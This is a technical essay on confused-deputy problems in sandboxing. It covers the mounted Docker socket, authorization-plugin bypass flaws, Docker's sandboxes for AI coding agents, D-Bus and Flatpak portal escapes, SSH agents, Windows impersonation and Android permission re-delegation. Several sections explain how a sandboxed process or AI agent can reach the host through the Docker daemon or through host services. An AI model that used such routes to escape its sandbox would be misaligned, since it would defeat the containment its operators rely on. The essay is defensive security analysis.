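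The two repairs work better together. The sandbox can block every connection except one to a broker, a small service that checks requests and passes on the acceptable ones. Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, argue that simple programs of this kind can limit what complex, untrusted programs are able to do, and that earlier security analyses overlooked this by assuming every program is hostile. A broker also leaves less code to inspect. Miller points out that when two groups of programs are connected only through a few members, those members' decisions determine how the groups can affect each other.

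If the child in the example could connect only to a broker that accepts writes to the child's own directory and one shared directory, it could cause writes in only those two directories, even though the synchronization service could still write to ten and the backup service to thirty more. This limit holds only if the broker and the synchronization service interpret each request in the same way. For example, the broker might approve a path that appears to lead to the shared directory, but the synchronization service might follow a link in that directory to another project. The child could then cause a write that the broker was supposed to prevent.

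## Mounting the Docker socket in a container

The Docker daemon carries out almost any request from a program that can connect to it. People often deliberately give restricted processes access to it by mounting its socket in a container. The socket then appears among the container's files, and programs inside can use it to send requests to the daemon.

### What the daemon does

The Docker command that a developer types runs a client, which does little of the work itself. According to McCune's *An Introduction to Docker Security*, the client sends requests to the daemon over HTTP. The daemon downloads images, which are packaged file systems that containers start from, and manages networks and containers. It relies on a second service called containerd and a tool called runc to start a container.

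Setting up a container involves mounting file systems, creating network interfaces and starting processes as other users. Linux normally reserves these operations for root, so the Docker daemon runs as root unless an administrator chooses rootless mode.

The socket accepts requests to list containers, read their logs, copy files in and out of them, build images and create new containers. A request to create a container also specifies how isolated the container should be. The caller can let it use the host's network, give it privileges that Docker usually withholds, or give it access to any directory on the host. Docker warns that a caller can share the host's entire file system with a container, and that the container can then change the file system without restriction.

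By default, only root and members of a group named "docker" can connect to the Docker socket. Before version 0.5.2, the daemon listened on a network port that was open to any program on the same machine, including browsers. A web page could therefore forge requests to the daemon, much as it could forge a payment request to a bank. Docker switched to a Unix socket, which ordinary file permissions can protect.

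### Why people mount the socket

Many companies use a pipeline that builds and tests a program after every change. The steps often run in containers, and a step may need to build an image or start a database to test against. Mounting the host's Docker socket in the container lets the step do both with the usual Docker commands.

Monitoring tools also often run in containers and use the socket to find other containers and measure their resource use. Some programs that route web traffic use it to learn which containers are running and where to send each request.

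AI coding agents need Docker for the same reasons as human developers. Docker's *Advanced configurations*, a guide to an early version of its sandbox for agents, lists these uses: starting applications made of several containers, building images for different processors and managing containers already on the host.

An alternative to mounting the socket is to run a second Docker daemon inside the container, known as Docker-in-Docker. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) points out that this requires elevated privileges, which undermine the container's isolation. Someone who wants to avoid a privileged container may therefore mount the socket instead, although this gives the container more power than it appears to.

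### Containers created on request

Suppose a test step runs in a container that has no network access and can write to only one project directory. Any process the step starts inherits these limits. The step then uses a mounted Docker socket to ask the daemon for a new container, which the daemon creates through containerd and runc. None of these programs descends from the step's container, so the new container doesn't inherit the step's limits. Its restrictions come from the request and the daemon's default settings. If the step requests access to the network and the whole host, the new container gets both.

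McCune demonstrates this on a disposable machine. A request from inside a container creates a second container without the usual isolation. The terminal is now in that second container, though it appears to be back on the host as root.

All five premises of the earlier argument hold here, and the Docker daemon has nearly every permission on the machine. In the argument's notation, D(s,p) for the daemon covers almost everything root can do, so shrinking P(p) hardly affects what the container can cause. Docker says that only trusted users should control the daemon. *Advanced configurations* warns that an agent with the socket may be able to escape its sandbox. Datadog's *Containers should not mount the Docker socket docker.sock inside them*, a rule for auditing Docker installations, says that processes with the socket could take full control of the host.

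A user on the host who belongs to the docker group can also gain root's powers through the daemon, so adding someone to that group effectively makes them an administrator.

### Why a read-only mount does not help

Docker can mount a file or directory as read-only, and some people mount the socket this way, believing that the container can then read Docker's state but not change it.

Mounting the Docker socket read-only stops the container from deleting the socket file or changing its permissions, but not from connecting to the daemon. Connecting requires write permission on the socket, which the kernel checks using the socket's owner, group and permission bits. The read-only setting leaves these unchanged. Once a process has connected, its messages go to the daemon and do not count as writes to the file system. The daemon receives the same requests as it would through an ordinary mount, with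 no indication that the mount is read-only.

A filter that allowed only read-only HTTP requests would still leave sensitive data exposed. Some of these requests return files from other containers, which may include private keys. Others return a container's environment variables, where programmers often put passwords.

### Reaching the daemon without the socket

A container can sometimes reach the Docker daemon even when the socket is not mounted in it. Docker Desktop, Docker's application for developers' computers, had a flaw that let containers reach the daemon through an internal network. According to the GCVE vulnerability record (2025), the daemon accepted requests sent this way without authentication, even if the user had turned off the setting that exposes the daemon on a network port. A malicious container could use these requests to create and control other containers.

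Docker fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-9074, in Docker Desktop 4.44.3, released on 20 August 2025. Docker warned in its advisory that the flaw could expose the user's files on the host, and that Enhanced Container Isolation, an optional feature that further isolates containers, did not prevent this. The Linux version was not affected because it did not use a network port for these requests, according to ThaiCERT's *Docker Releases Patch for CVE-2025-9074 Vulnerability in Docker Desktop*.

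Someone who checked only for mounted sockets would have judged these containers safe. The check needed to cover every route by which a container could reach the daemon. Docker's security guide similarly warns operators who expose the daemon over a network that a firewall blocking other machines may still let the host's own containers connect.

### Whether the daemon is a confused deputy

People often describe the mounted socket as a confused deputy problem, and they have a reasonable case. The daemon uses root's authority for a caller that has much less, and the caller designates the host directory to use. The daemon qualifies under the broad definition in *Proof-of-Continuity*, which only requires that a deputy use a privilege the requester lacks.

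The argument against calling the Docker daemon a confused deputy is that it gives every caller the access its programmers intended. Docker's *Access authorization plugin* describes the default authorization model as "all or nothing", meaning that anyone who can connect to the daemon can give it any command. That includes a command to share the host's file system with a new container.

The default Docker daemon is not a confused deputy by Hardy's narrower definition, which requires a deputy to have authority from at least two sources, as Tymshare's compiler did. The daemon has only the authority of the operator who runs it as root. Its callers designate objects but give it no authority of their own, so it cannot confuse one source's authority with another's. It is one of the services that offer their full power to any caller, and the mistake was to connect it to a process that should not have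 that power.

Docker does not guarantee by default that the daemon will apply a calling container's restrictions to its requests. If it did, it would make sense to treat those restrictions as a second set of rights that the daemon ought to respect. An administrator can add rules that give some callers fewer rights than others. The daemon then has to tell these callers apart, and it can make mistakes about them.

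Programs that use the daemon can be confused deputies even when the daemon is not. Docker's security guide warns that when a web server creates containers for its users, a malicious user may supply parameters that make Docker create arbitrary containers. A user might be entitled to one small container, while the server's connection to the daemon lets it create any container. If the server passes on the user's parameters unchecked, it may use the operator's authority to create a container the user isn't entitled to.

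The daemon has also had flaws similar to Hardy's case when copying files between the host and a container. Docker's *release notes* describe three, which version 29.5.1 fixed in May 2026. In one, the daemon looked in the container's file system for a program to decompress an archive while running as root on the host, so a malicious container could supply the program. In the other two, a process in the container could alter the file system while the daemon was working, making the daemon create files or mount a directory in the wrong place on the host.

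In all three cases, the person who requested the copy had a right to use the daemon's authority, but the container influenced which program or location the daemon used. The daemon's programmers had to change how it looked up names. Restricting who can connect to the socket would not have fixed this, because the malicious container never had to connect.

### Authorization plugins

The most direct way to limit which requests the daemon accepts is an authorization plugin, a separate program that must approve each request before the daemon carries it out and again before the daemon returns the result. An administrator can install several plugins, and all of them must approve. If one returns an error, the daemon refuses the request.

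A plugin receives the request and the caller's user name, if there is one. By default, the daemon takes the name from a certificate the caller presents over an encrypted network connection. A container using a mounted Unix socket presents no certificate, so a plugin has to base its decision mostly on the contents of the request.

A plugin does not always receive the full request. The documentation says that plugins receive request bodies only if they are in JSON, a text format, although the daemon also acts on bodies in other formats. Requests that use another protocol, gRPC, bypass plugins. When a caller starts a program inside an existing container, the plugin receives the initial request but not the data that follows. A plugin also has to interpret JSON exactly as the daemon does, or it may approve one request while the daemon carries out a different one.

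Plugins have failed in a similar way more than once. In 2018, researchers found that a specially constructed request could make the daemon omit the body when it passed the request to a plugin. A plugin that checked the body for forbidden settings would find none and might approve the request. According to Docker, version 18.09.1 fixed this in January 2019, but version 19.03 and later versions lacked the fix. Docker discovered the omission in April 2024 and released patches that July.

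The repair was incomplete, because another kind of request could reach the plugin without its body. Docker describes this flaw in *CVE-2026-34040* and fixed it in version 29.3.1, in March 2026. Docker's release notes list no further bypass of authorization plugins up to version 29.10.1, released on 24 November 2026.

Docker rated exploitation as unlikely in both cases, and only installations with plugins were affected. McCune says that plugins are not widely used, but the failures still matter to anyone who relies on one to make a mounted socket safe. A plugin that refused every request it could not fully evaluate would have resisted attacks that relied on the missing body, and Docker now recommends this design. Both advisories recommended that administrators who could not update immediately limit access to trusted parties.

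### Filtering proxies

A filtering proxy is a broker between a container and the Docker daemon. The container gets the proxy's socket or network address instead of Docker's, and the proxy forwards only the kinds of request on its allowlist. A monitoring tool, for example, might be able to list containers but not create them.

The proxy usually cannot identify its callers any better than the daemon can. Administrators therefore tend to give each application its own proxy, so that the connection determines which rules apply. This avoids certificates, but a machine with three applications needs three proxies.

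A filtering proxy works best for applications with simple needs. A monitoring tool doesn't need to create containers, so the proxy can block that request outright. A test pipeline does need to create them, so the proxy has to inspect the details of each creation request, including every setting that could weaken the new container's isolation. Like a plugin, it may miss something or interpret it differently from the daemon. The list of allowed requests is also fairly coarse, so a tool that needs a container's labels may have to receive its environment variables too.

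Docker Desktop can restrict which commands a container may send through a mounted socket. Version 4.46.0 ignored the configuration for these restrictions, so they had no effect until Docker fixed the bug in version 4.47.0, in September 2025. The mounted socket kept working, so an administrator could easily have missed the problem.

### A daemon without root

Rootless Docker runs the daemon under an ordinary user's account. Programs in its containers can still appear to run as root, but Linux maps that identity to the ordinary user on the host. When McCune runs the same web server under both daemons, the host lists it as root's process under the standard daemon and as the user's process under the rootless one.

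Running the Docker daemon in rootless mode reduces its permissions but doesn't make it more selective about the requests it accepts. A container with the rootless daemon's socket can no longer get the daemon to replace system files or read another user's documents, but it can still have the daemon start a container with the user's whole home directory mounted.

On a server with many users, this is a large improvement. It helps less on a laptop with one user, where the most valuable files are often that user's source code, documents and saved keys. A developer who put a program in a container to protect those files would still lose that protection by mounting the rootless socket.

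### A separate daemon in a virtual machine

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a Docker daemon inside one can run as root without being root on the host. If a container or an AI agent in the virtual machine can reach only that daemon, it can create containers with every protection removed, but those containers will still be inside the virtual machine.

Software builds and tests usually do not depend on the host's other containers, so a private daemon works well for them. A tool that monitors those containers cannot use a private daemon, which has no record of them.

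Docker-in-Docker also provides a private daemon, but runs it in a privileged container that shares the host's kernel. The virtual machine avoids this weakness but uses more memory and disk space. *Why MicroVMs* says that there is "no tradeoff" in Docker's version, but Docker's *Architecture*, from the same product's documentation, acknowledges a higher resource overhead. Each sandbox needs its own virtual machine and daemon, and sandboxes do not share the images they download.

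### How Docker changed its sandbox for AI agents

Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for AI coding agents, first used containers and later switched to virtual machines. The experimental version ran each agent in a container, and users could choose to mount the host's Docker socket in it. *Advanced configurations* warned that this gave the agent full access to the Docker daemon, which has root-level privileges, and told users to do it only if they fully trusted the code the agent was working with. This condition is hard to meet because people often use a sandbox when they do not fully trust the code.

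On 30 January 2026, Docker (2026) announced a version for macOS and Windows that ran each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine designed to start quickly. The agent could still build images and run containers, but it used a daemon inside the microVM and had no access to the host's daemon. Docker's documentation now recommends a container with a mounted socket only for trusted tools.

*Why MicroVMs* overstated the new design's isolation in April when it said that the design left "no path back to the host". The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reported two flaws that could expose host files or Unix sockets outside the project directory. An exposed socket could restore the kind of access the private daemon was meant to remove. Docker fixed both flaws in version 0.42.0, and there were no reports that anyone had exploited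 them.

The sandbox also depends on services outside the microVM by design. An agent reaches its MCP servers through a gateway on the host, and some of those servers run on the host too. A server that the user has registered and that comes as a container image runs on the host's Docker. The agent can use only the tools that the server offers, which gives it much less power than access to the daemon would, but safety still depends on what those tools will do. Docker's gateway can check tool calls against an administrator's policy before they reach the server.

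Another host service adds API keys to the agent's outgoing requests. These keys are secrets that identify a developer's account to an online service, and adding them on the host lets the agent use the account without having the key inside the microVM. A user approves the service that a key is for, and Docker records the permitted destinations. But according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), from version 0.43.0 until version 0.55.0 the host service did not enforce those destinations for third-party kits, which are add-on packages for the sandbox. If a user had approved a service and later launched a maliciously altered kit, the kit could specify a different destination and receive the key.

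This fits Hardy's definition better than the mounted socket does. The developer authorized the host service to use a key with one company, the kit designated another recipient, and the host service sent the key to that recipient. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic, and that the security logs did not show that the host service had added a key to the request. Docker released the fix on 30 November 2026.

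## Desktop and phone services that act for restricted programs

A typical Linux desktop comes with many services that act for other programs by showing notifications, storing settings, holding keys and starting applications. Most run under the user's account rather than as root, but on a personal computer that account owns nearly everything worth protecting.

### The message bus

Many desktop services share a single socket through D-Bus, a messaging system in which programs connect to a central message bus that passes messages between them. Each message names a service and the operation requested of it. A logged-in user normally has a session bus for their own programs, and the machine has a system bus for the services that manage it. A sandboxed program may need the session bus for something as harmless as showing a notification, but including the bus's socket in the sandbox also gives the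 program access to every other service on that bus.

One of these services is a copy of systemd that runs under the user's account and starts programs on request. If a sandboxed program uses it to run a command, systemd becomes the parent of the new process, so the process inherits nothing from the sandbox. The documentation of Bubblewrap, a tool that builds sandboxes for Flatpak and other software, warns that a program may be able to use anything mounted in its sandbox to gain privileges. It gives the example of a D-Bus socket, through which the program can run commands via systemd.

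According to *Containers1*, a proposal for changing D-Bus, desktop developers do not consider the session bus a security boundary, and various services on it offer operations that amount to running arbitrary code. Like the Docker daemon, these services give every caller this power by design, so they are not confused deputies in Hardy's sense.

Simon McVittie writes in *Linux: Disabling network namespaces* (2024) that an app with direct access to the session bus is effectively not sandboxed. Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions* advises against such access except for development tools. But the D-Bus integration in podbox, a container tool, mounts the whole session bus unless the user sets up filtering, according to podbox's *D-Bus Proxy*. A program that opens windows also needs the display server's socket. While building a sandbox by hand, sloonz found that socket in the same directory as the session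 bus and a socket for SSH keys, so mounting the whole directory would have exposed all three.

### Filtering the bus

Bubblewrap's documentation recommends filtering D-Bus messages with a proxy called xdg-dbus-proxy. Flatpak, a system for distributing and sandboxing Linux desktop apps, runs one for each app that uses D-Bus. The app connects to the proxy's socket instead of the bus's socket, and the proxy forwards only the messages that the app's rules allow. The rules mostly list the services that the app may contact and the names under which it may offer its own.

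Such rules limit which services an app can reach, but they don't change what those services will do. *Containers1* gives the example of dconf, a service that stores settings for many programs. An app should be able to change only its own settings, but it could access either all of dconf or none of it. Flatpak says that most apps built with newer software libraries no longer need direct access.

The proxy can also apply its rules incorrectly. McVittie (2026), in *xdg-dbus-proxy*, reported that versions 0.1.6 and 0.1.7 let sandboxed apps receive more broadcasts than their rules allowed. A broadcast is a message that a service sends to any program listening. The flaw let apps receive extra information, which was Lampson's concern, but did not let them request anything new. Version 0.1.8 fixed it, but the fix could break apps unless some sandboxing tools adjusted their rules.

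Besides D-Bus, sandboxed apps may have sockets for the display and sound, which use their own message formats. McVittie noted in 2024 that, of these, only D-Bus had a proxy.

### Portals and the file dialog

Flatpak's brokers are called portals. GNOME's *Flatpak* (2018) describes them as D-Bus services designed to be safe to expose to untrusted apps. Apps use portals to open files, print and take screenshots, among other things. Portals originated in Flatpak, but Snapcraft's *XDG desktop portals* now calls them a common standard for Linux desktops.

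By default, a Flatpak app cannot see the user's documents. When the user wants to open one, the app sends a request to a portal, which shows a file dialog that runs outside the sandbox. The portal makes a file available to the app, in a special directory, only if the user selects it. The app can see only the part of that directory that holds files granted to it.

The app doesn't have to name a file because the user, who has the right to open it, chooses it and grants access with the same click. At Tymshare, one party named the file and another supplied the authority. A malicious app cannot choose a document itself, but it can still mislead the user about why it wants one.

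The portals' designers preferred this to a yes-or-no question because people tend to dismiss such questions without much thought. When a portal does need a decision, it can save the answer in a database called the permission store and reuse it. It therefore has to check which app is asking and whether the user has already decided. Some portals show no dialog because one would be impractical, so their safety depends on their own rules.

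### A portal that starts programs

Web browsers divide their work among many processes and put those that handle web pages in a tighter sandbox than the browser itself. A browser packaged with Flatpak has trouble building that inner sandbox because it would need to create namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of the system. Flatpak blocks most apps from creating namespaces because doing so exposes a lot of kernel code to attack. The browser instead calls a service, the Flatpak portal, to start the web page process in a new sandbox.

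The new process does not descend from the browser, so the kernel does not pass on the browser's restrictions, and the portal's code has to recreate them. MITRE's *CVE-2021-21261* (2021) states that the portal was meant to give the new sandbox the same security settings as the caller or stricter ones. The kernel enforces this rule for ordinary child processes.

In *CVE-2021-21261*, McVittie (2021) reported finding a way for an app to break out of its sandbox through this portal. An app could legitimately specify environment variables for the new process, but the portal also passed them to the command that builds the new sandbox, and that command runs outside any sandbox with the user's full rights. Some variables make a program load additional code when it starts. Because the command trusted the variables it received, a malicious app could use them to run its own code on the host.

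This is close to what happened to Hardy's compiler. The command had the user's authority so that it could build a sandbox, but it used that authority to run code that the app specified.

Flatpak fixed the flaw in versions 1.8.5 and 1.10.0. It now turns the variables into instructions for bubblewrap, which applies them inside the new sandbox (McVittie, 2021). McVittie also made Flatpak check that bubblewrap's own environment is empty before starting it. This fix does not need a list of dangerous variables, which would require regular updates like a list of sensitive files in SYSX. Users who could not update could turn the portal off, but according to MITRE's record, many apps would then stop working correctly.

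The same portal failed again in 2026. An app can ask it to make additional files visible in the new sandbox. According to *4 security fixes in Flatpak, including critical CVE-2026-34078* (Solar Designer, 2026), the portal accepted paths that the app could turn into symbolic links, file system entries that point to another location. Flatpak followed the link and mounted whatever it pointed to on the host. Any Flatpak app could therefore read and change files outside its sandbox, and use that access to run code there. The synchronization service's broker in the earlier example could fail in the same way.

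Version 1.16.4 fixed the flaw in April, and version 1.16.5 repaired things the fix had broken. On 30 June, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-34078* (2026) still listed several long-term releases as vulnerable, including 20.04, 22.04 and 24.04.

Both flaws arose because the program building the sandbox used the user's rights to act on details the caller supplied. A portal that lets an app choose how programs are started has to check every option it accepts. The file dialog takes far less input from the app, so there is less to get wrong.

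### Key agents

SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote Unix machine, can identify a user by a private key, a secret value used to produce signatures that the remote machine can verify without knowing the secret. A key agent, such as ssh-agent, is a service that keeps these keys in memory so that the user does not have to type a passphrase for every login. When the user logs in, the SSH program sends the key agent data to sign and receives the signature. The key agent has no operation that returns the private key.

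A sandboxed program with the key agent's socket cannot copy the key, but it can use the key to log in to any machine that accepts it. Damien Miller writes in *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol*, the standard for these requests, that being able to contact a key agent is usually enough to use its keys. The protocol is designed mainly to prevent copying, and Miller acknowledges that an attacker may still be able to use the keys without permission.

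Keeping the key outside the sandbox still helps, because a program that loses access to the socket can no longer sign anything, whereas a stolen copy of the key would work until the user replaced it. But the program may need only one login to delete files on the remote machine or install something there.

A user can set a key to expire, or require the key agent to ask for confirmation before each use. Damien Miller, in *SSH agent restriction* (2022), says that people seldom use these options and that an attacker can get around the confirmation fairly easily. A user who is expecting to log in somewhere may approve an attacker's request, because the dialog cannot show which machine the login is for.

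OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, addressed this in version 8.9 by letting users limit a key to particular destinations. The SSH program first gives the key agent proof, signed by the server, of which server it has connected to. The agent then matches the data it has been asked to sign to that server, and refuses to sign if the server is not on the key's list. If the key is limited to the company's code server, a sandboxed build program with access to the agent's socket could use the key to log in only there.

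Restricting an SSH key to certain destinations works only for logins. Developers also use SSH keys to sign changes to source code, but the data being signed does not include a destination, so the key agent will not sign it with a restricted key. Docker's host service for API keys has the same general design as a key agent, and its flaw in 2026 was that it did not enforce destinations.

SSH can also forward access to a key agent, so that programs on a remote machine can send it requests. An attacker who controls that machine can then use the keys too. Previously, a key agent could not tell these requests apart from local ones. It can now limit which keys are available through each machine, but Miller warns that a compromised machine can still use the keys it is allowed to use and can pass that access on to others.

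### What a service can learn about its caller

A key's list of destinations applies to every caller. To give sandboxed programs less access than other programs, a service has to tell them apart, and the information the kernel supplies is not well suited to that.

Damien Miller suggests in his standard that key agents check a program's user ID, which keeps out programs run by other users. But a sandboxed program has the same user ID as the user's other programs, so the check doesn't keep it out.

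The process ID, the number that identifies a running process, is more useful because a service can look up other information with it. Flatpak puts a file in every sandbox that identifies the app, and processes inside cannot change this file. A portal finds the file through the process ID of whoever is connected to it. But Linux assigns these numbers in order and starts again when it runs out. *Containers1* describes them as 15 bits long, which allows 32,768 values. This creates a race:

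1. A sandboxed program connects to a service, and the service notes its process ID.
2. The program exits.
3. Other programs start until the numbers wrap around, and an unsandboxed program gets the old number.
4. The service looks up the number and finds the unsandboxed program.

Flatpak makes this race unlikely because the portal sees the process ID of the app's D-Bus proxy, which normally keeps running as long as the app does. In *On the Usefulness of SO_PEERPIDFD*, Sebastian Wick considers the lookup still technically vulnerable, but much harder to attack.

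Linux 6.5 added a better solution, which lets a service ask the kernel for a file descriptor that refers to the process at the other end of a connection and never to a different one. Boccassi added support for these descriptors to D-Bus. The Linux Plumbers Conference slides *PID FDs* (2024) call for programs that get process IDs from D-Bus to switch to them.

This identifies the process reliably, but a service must still find out whether it is sandboxed. Wick points out that every sandboxing system stores this information differently. Flatpak records it in its file, and Snap, a similar system from Ubuntu's developers, has a command for looking it up. Firejail gives services practically no way to find out. In *SO_PEERPIDFD Gets More Useful* (October 2025), Wick proposes that every sandboxing system attach a label to the process's control group, a kernel grouping that every process belongs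 to, so that services could read the label the same way for any sandbox.

The proposal needs the cooperation of whoever creates the sandbox. This is harder to get with Landlock, because any program can sandbox itself without telling anyone. *Sandbox IDs with Landlock* (FOSDEM 2025) describes new IDs that connect a process to its sandbox, and a planned interface for looking up information about the sandbox.

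In *SO_PEERCRED and pidfd*, a 2020 discussion on the Linux kernel mailing list, Eric Biederman questioned whether services should base their trust on the calling process, writing that most such schemes he had seen were exploitable for reasons other than races. For example, a process can change which program file the kernel lists for it and so fool a service that trusts callers by their program file.

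A service can give every sandbox its own socket, so that the socket a request arrives on identifies the app and the service does not have to look up the caller. Wayland, the newer of the two main display systems on Linux, supports this. The method works only if the sandbox does not also contain the service's ordinary socket, and something has to create a new per-sandbox socket each time an app starts.

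### Acting with the caller's rights on Windows

A service that knows who its caller is must still determine what the caller may do. Windows services can leave much of this to the operating system through impersonation. Every Windows process has an access token, a record of its user, groups and privileges that the system checks when the process tries to use a protected resource. As Microsoft describes it, a service can attach a client's token to one of its threads, which are separate lines of execution within a process. While that thread works on the client's request, the system checks the client's rights rather than the service's. The thread then returns to the service's own token.

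Impersonation is similar to Hardy's hat-switching call, but it suits sandboxes better than changing user identity on Linux does. Many Windows sandboxes restrict a program by giving it a token with fewer rights, so a service that impersonates the program takes on those restrictions too, but not any that are outside the token. If the note-taking service from the earlier example ran on Windows and impersonated the converter, the system could refuse to open the notes file.

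The service's programmers have to decide when to impersonate the client, because a request may involve some steps that need the client's rights and others, such as writing to a log, that need the service's own. If impersonation fails and the programmers did not check for the failure, the service carries out the request with its own rights and may become a confused deputy.

Impersonation also puts clients at risk, because a malicious service could use the rights of a powerful client that connects to it. Microsoft's *Impersonation Levels (Authorization)* lists four levels of impersonation. The lowest prevents the service from identifying the client. The second lets the service look up the client's identity and privileges but not act with them. The third lets it act as the client on the same machine, and the fourth lets it do so on other machines as well. Clients can choose the level for several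 common types of connection.

The fourth level, delegation, covers chains of services. If a synchronization service passes a request to a backup service on another machine, the backup service can apply the rights of the original client. But Microsoft's *Client Impersonation* explains that the second service cannot distinguish the first service's requests from the client's. It cannot give the first service only some of the client's rights, so it will also accept requests that the client never intended.

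### Permission re-delegation on Android

Android avoids the identification problem by giving each app its own user ID, so an app that receives a request can find out which app sent it and what permissions the sender has. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) studied whether apps used this information.

In Android 2.2, the user approved an app's permissions when installing it. Permissions covered actions such as using the camera, reading the user's location and sending text messages. Apps could also offer functions to other apps. Re-delegation happens when an app that has a permission uses it for an app that lacks it, without involving the user. The system allowed this because it checked only the permissions of the app that made the final call.

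Felt and colleagues collected the 16 apps that came with Android, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones, 872 in total. They counted an app as at risk if it had significant permissions and accepted background requests from any other app. They found 320 such apps (37%), including 11 of the 16 that came with Android.

The share of apps that were vulnerable may be lower than 37%, because an app might use its permissions only for things that other apps cannot trigger, or check its callers in code that the count did not cover. Such checks probably made little difference, since Felt and colleagues found one on a background function in only one of 50 randomly chosen apps with public functions.

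The researchers built a tool that searched the 11 at-risk system apps for paths from a public function to a protected operation, then wrote test programs to see whether the paths worked. They confirmed 15 vulnerabilities in five apps, and another app could exploit all 15 without any visible sign. The Settings app, for example, had a function for switching Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on and off. Its programmers meant it for the app's own buttons, but it accepted the same message from any app. At another app's request, the clock app would sound an alarm and vibrate the phone until the user stopped the clock app.

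The tool missed some kinds of path, so the system apps may have had more flaws. Felt and colleagues did not test the 309 other at-risk apps in this way. The study gives good evidence that the problem existed in software on every Android 2.2 phone, but much weaker evidence of how common exploitable flaws were among apps in general.

### Reducing a service's permissions on each request

Felt and colleagues proposed a change to the operating system called IPC Inspection, where IPC stands for communication between processes. When an app r sends a request to an app d, the system reduces d's permissions to those that both apps have:

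P(d) after the request = P(d) ∩ P(r)

The symbol ∩ means that only items in both sets remain. If d may use the camera, the internet and text messages, and r may use only the internet, d can use only the internet while it handles r's request. Lampson's transitivity rule, applied to permissions, means that if d then contacts a third app, that app also loses every permission that r lacks.

A service that became more restricted with every request would soon be useless. The system therefore starts a separate copy of the app to handle a request from a less privileged app, and the copy the user is working with keeps its permissions. Some apps, such as a music player that has to keep track of one playlist, cannot run as several copies. They can instead refuse requests from apps that lack the necessary permissions.

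IPC Inspection stopped all the attacks that Felt and colleagues had built, without any work by the developers of the vulnerable apps. But it interferes with apps that intentionally provide services to other apps. An app for finding beers used a separate barcode scanner, which asked the user before doing anything sensitive. Under IPC Inspection, the beer app would need permission to use the camera, although it never used the camera directly. An app that recorded which songs the user had played would need four more permissions just to contact the music player, including some that the player did not use for this purpose.

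Such apps would end up with more direct permissions than before, which works against the aim of a sandbox. Felt and colleagues suggested asking the user to approve the combination of apps in these cases, but did not build that feature. In a random sample of 20 apps, 11 deliberately offered or used functions of this kind and might have needed changes.

The method also leaves some gaps, partly to keep apps working. It does not reduce an app's permissions when the app receives a reply, so a malicious reply can still influence what the app does. An app that saves a request and carries it out later does so with its full permissions. An app that has already obtained the user's location for itself can still pass that location on.

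Android has not adopted IPC Inspection. Since version 6.0, released in 2015, it has asked users to approve sensitive permissions while an app is running instead of at installation. This gives users more control over which apps hold a permission, but an app that holds one can still use it on another app's behalf. Android 12, released in 2021, addressed accidental exposure more directly by requiring apps built for it to state whether other apps can use each component that advertises the kinds of message it handles. Previously, such components were open to other apps by default.

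Android 12 also introduced a way for an app to tell the system which other app it is requesting protected data for, so that the system can check both apps' permissions. This is much closer to IPC Inspection, but developers have to choose to use it. Felt and colleagues had rejected any defense that relied on developers making that choice, because a developer whose app misuses a permission for another app usually suffers no harm from it.

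## Whether capabilities solve the problem

Windows impersonation and Android's IPC Inspection both let a program name an object, then adjust whose rights apply. Hardy thought it was a mistake to separate an object's name from the right to use it. He wanted programs to use capabilities, which provide both together.

### The billing file under capabilities

Tymshare's system used one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write to and another to authorize the writing, which Hardy saw as a sign of poor design. In his solution, the compiler has its own capability to the statistics file, which it uses to write statistics. The customer who runs the compiler supplies another capability for the debugging output. Each capability both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so the compiler needs no text name for either file and the system does not have to search for a right that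 fits.

Suppose the customer who learned the name (SYSX)BILL tries again on such a system. The name is no use, because the compiler accepts a capability as the destination, not text. The customer would need to get a capability to the billing file from something that holds one, such as the SYSX directory, but has no access to that directory. The attempt fails before the compiler has anywhere to write, so the billing information is not overwritten.

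The statistics file, which a narrow access list would have left exposed, is also safe. The compiler can still write to it, but only where its code uses the capability for that file. A customer cannot make the compiler use that capability by choosing a file name. An administrator with a capability to some file in SYSX can still send debugging output there. Nobody has to change the compiler when a new sensitive file appears.

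The programmers could still make a mistake, such as sending debugging output through the statistics capability. But that error would occur for every customer who asked for debugging output, so ordinary testing would probably find it. The fault at Tymshare, by contrast, appeared only when somebody supplied a particular name.

Hardy's company, Key Logic, built an operating system called KeyKOS entirely on capabilities. Its designers had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage, but Hardy reported that their systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced several other mechanisms. He gave no measurements, and he was writing about his own company's product. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introductory essay, gives better evidence that the design was workable, describing commercial KeyKOS installations with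 processes that ran for years.

### Passing an open file on Unix

Unix already has something close to a capability, the file descriptor, which refers to an open file. The UT Austin slides use descriptors to fix the compiler. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler by inheritance or over a Unix socket. The two programs need a convention, such as sending debugging output to descriptor 3. The launcher has no right to write to the billing file, so it cannot open that file if the user names it.

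People do something similar whenever they redirect a program's output on the command line. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005), in *The Structure of Authority*, compare two commands that copy one file to another:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the cp command, the shell (the program that interprets commands) passes the two file names as text, and cp opens the files itself. Because the user might name any of their files, cp needs access to all of them. In the cat command, the shell opens both files and passes cat the descriptors, so for this copy cat needs only to read one file and write to the other.

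On an ordinary Unix system, though, both programs run with all of the user's authority, so a malicious version of cat could ignore its descriptors and open anything the user owns. Confining cat still requires a sandbox, but passing descriptors makes a tight one practical. Landlock would work well here because its file rules do not affect files that a process opened before entering the sandbox. If the rules let each program open only its own program files, cat could still make the copy, but cp would fail.

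The synchronization service from the earlier example could also accept descriptors. The sandboxed child process would open a file and send the service its descriptor instead of naming one of ten directories. The child can open files for writing in only one directory, so it could not supply a writable descriptor for the other nine unless somebody had given it one. The service would keep its permissions for all ten directories but would not use them to choose where the child's content goes.

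### Why access lists and capabilities differ

Access lists and capabilities can look like two ways of storing the same table. The table has a row for each program and a column for each file, and each cell shows what that program may do with that file. Access lists store each column with its file, and capability systems store each row with its program.

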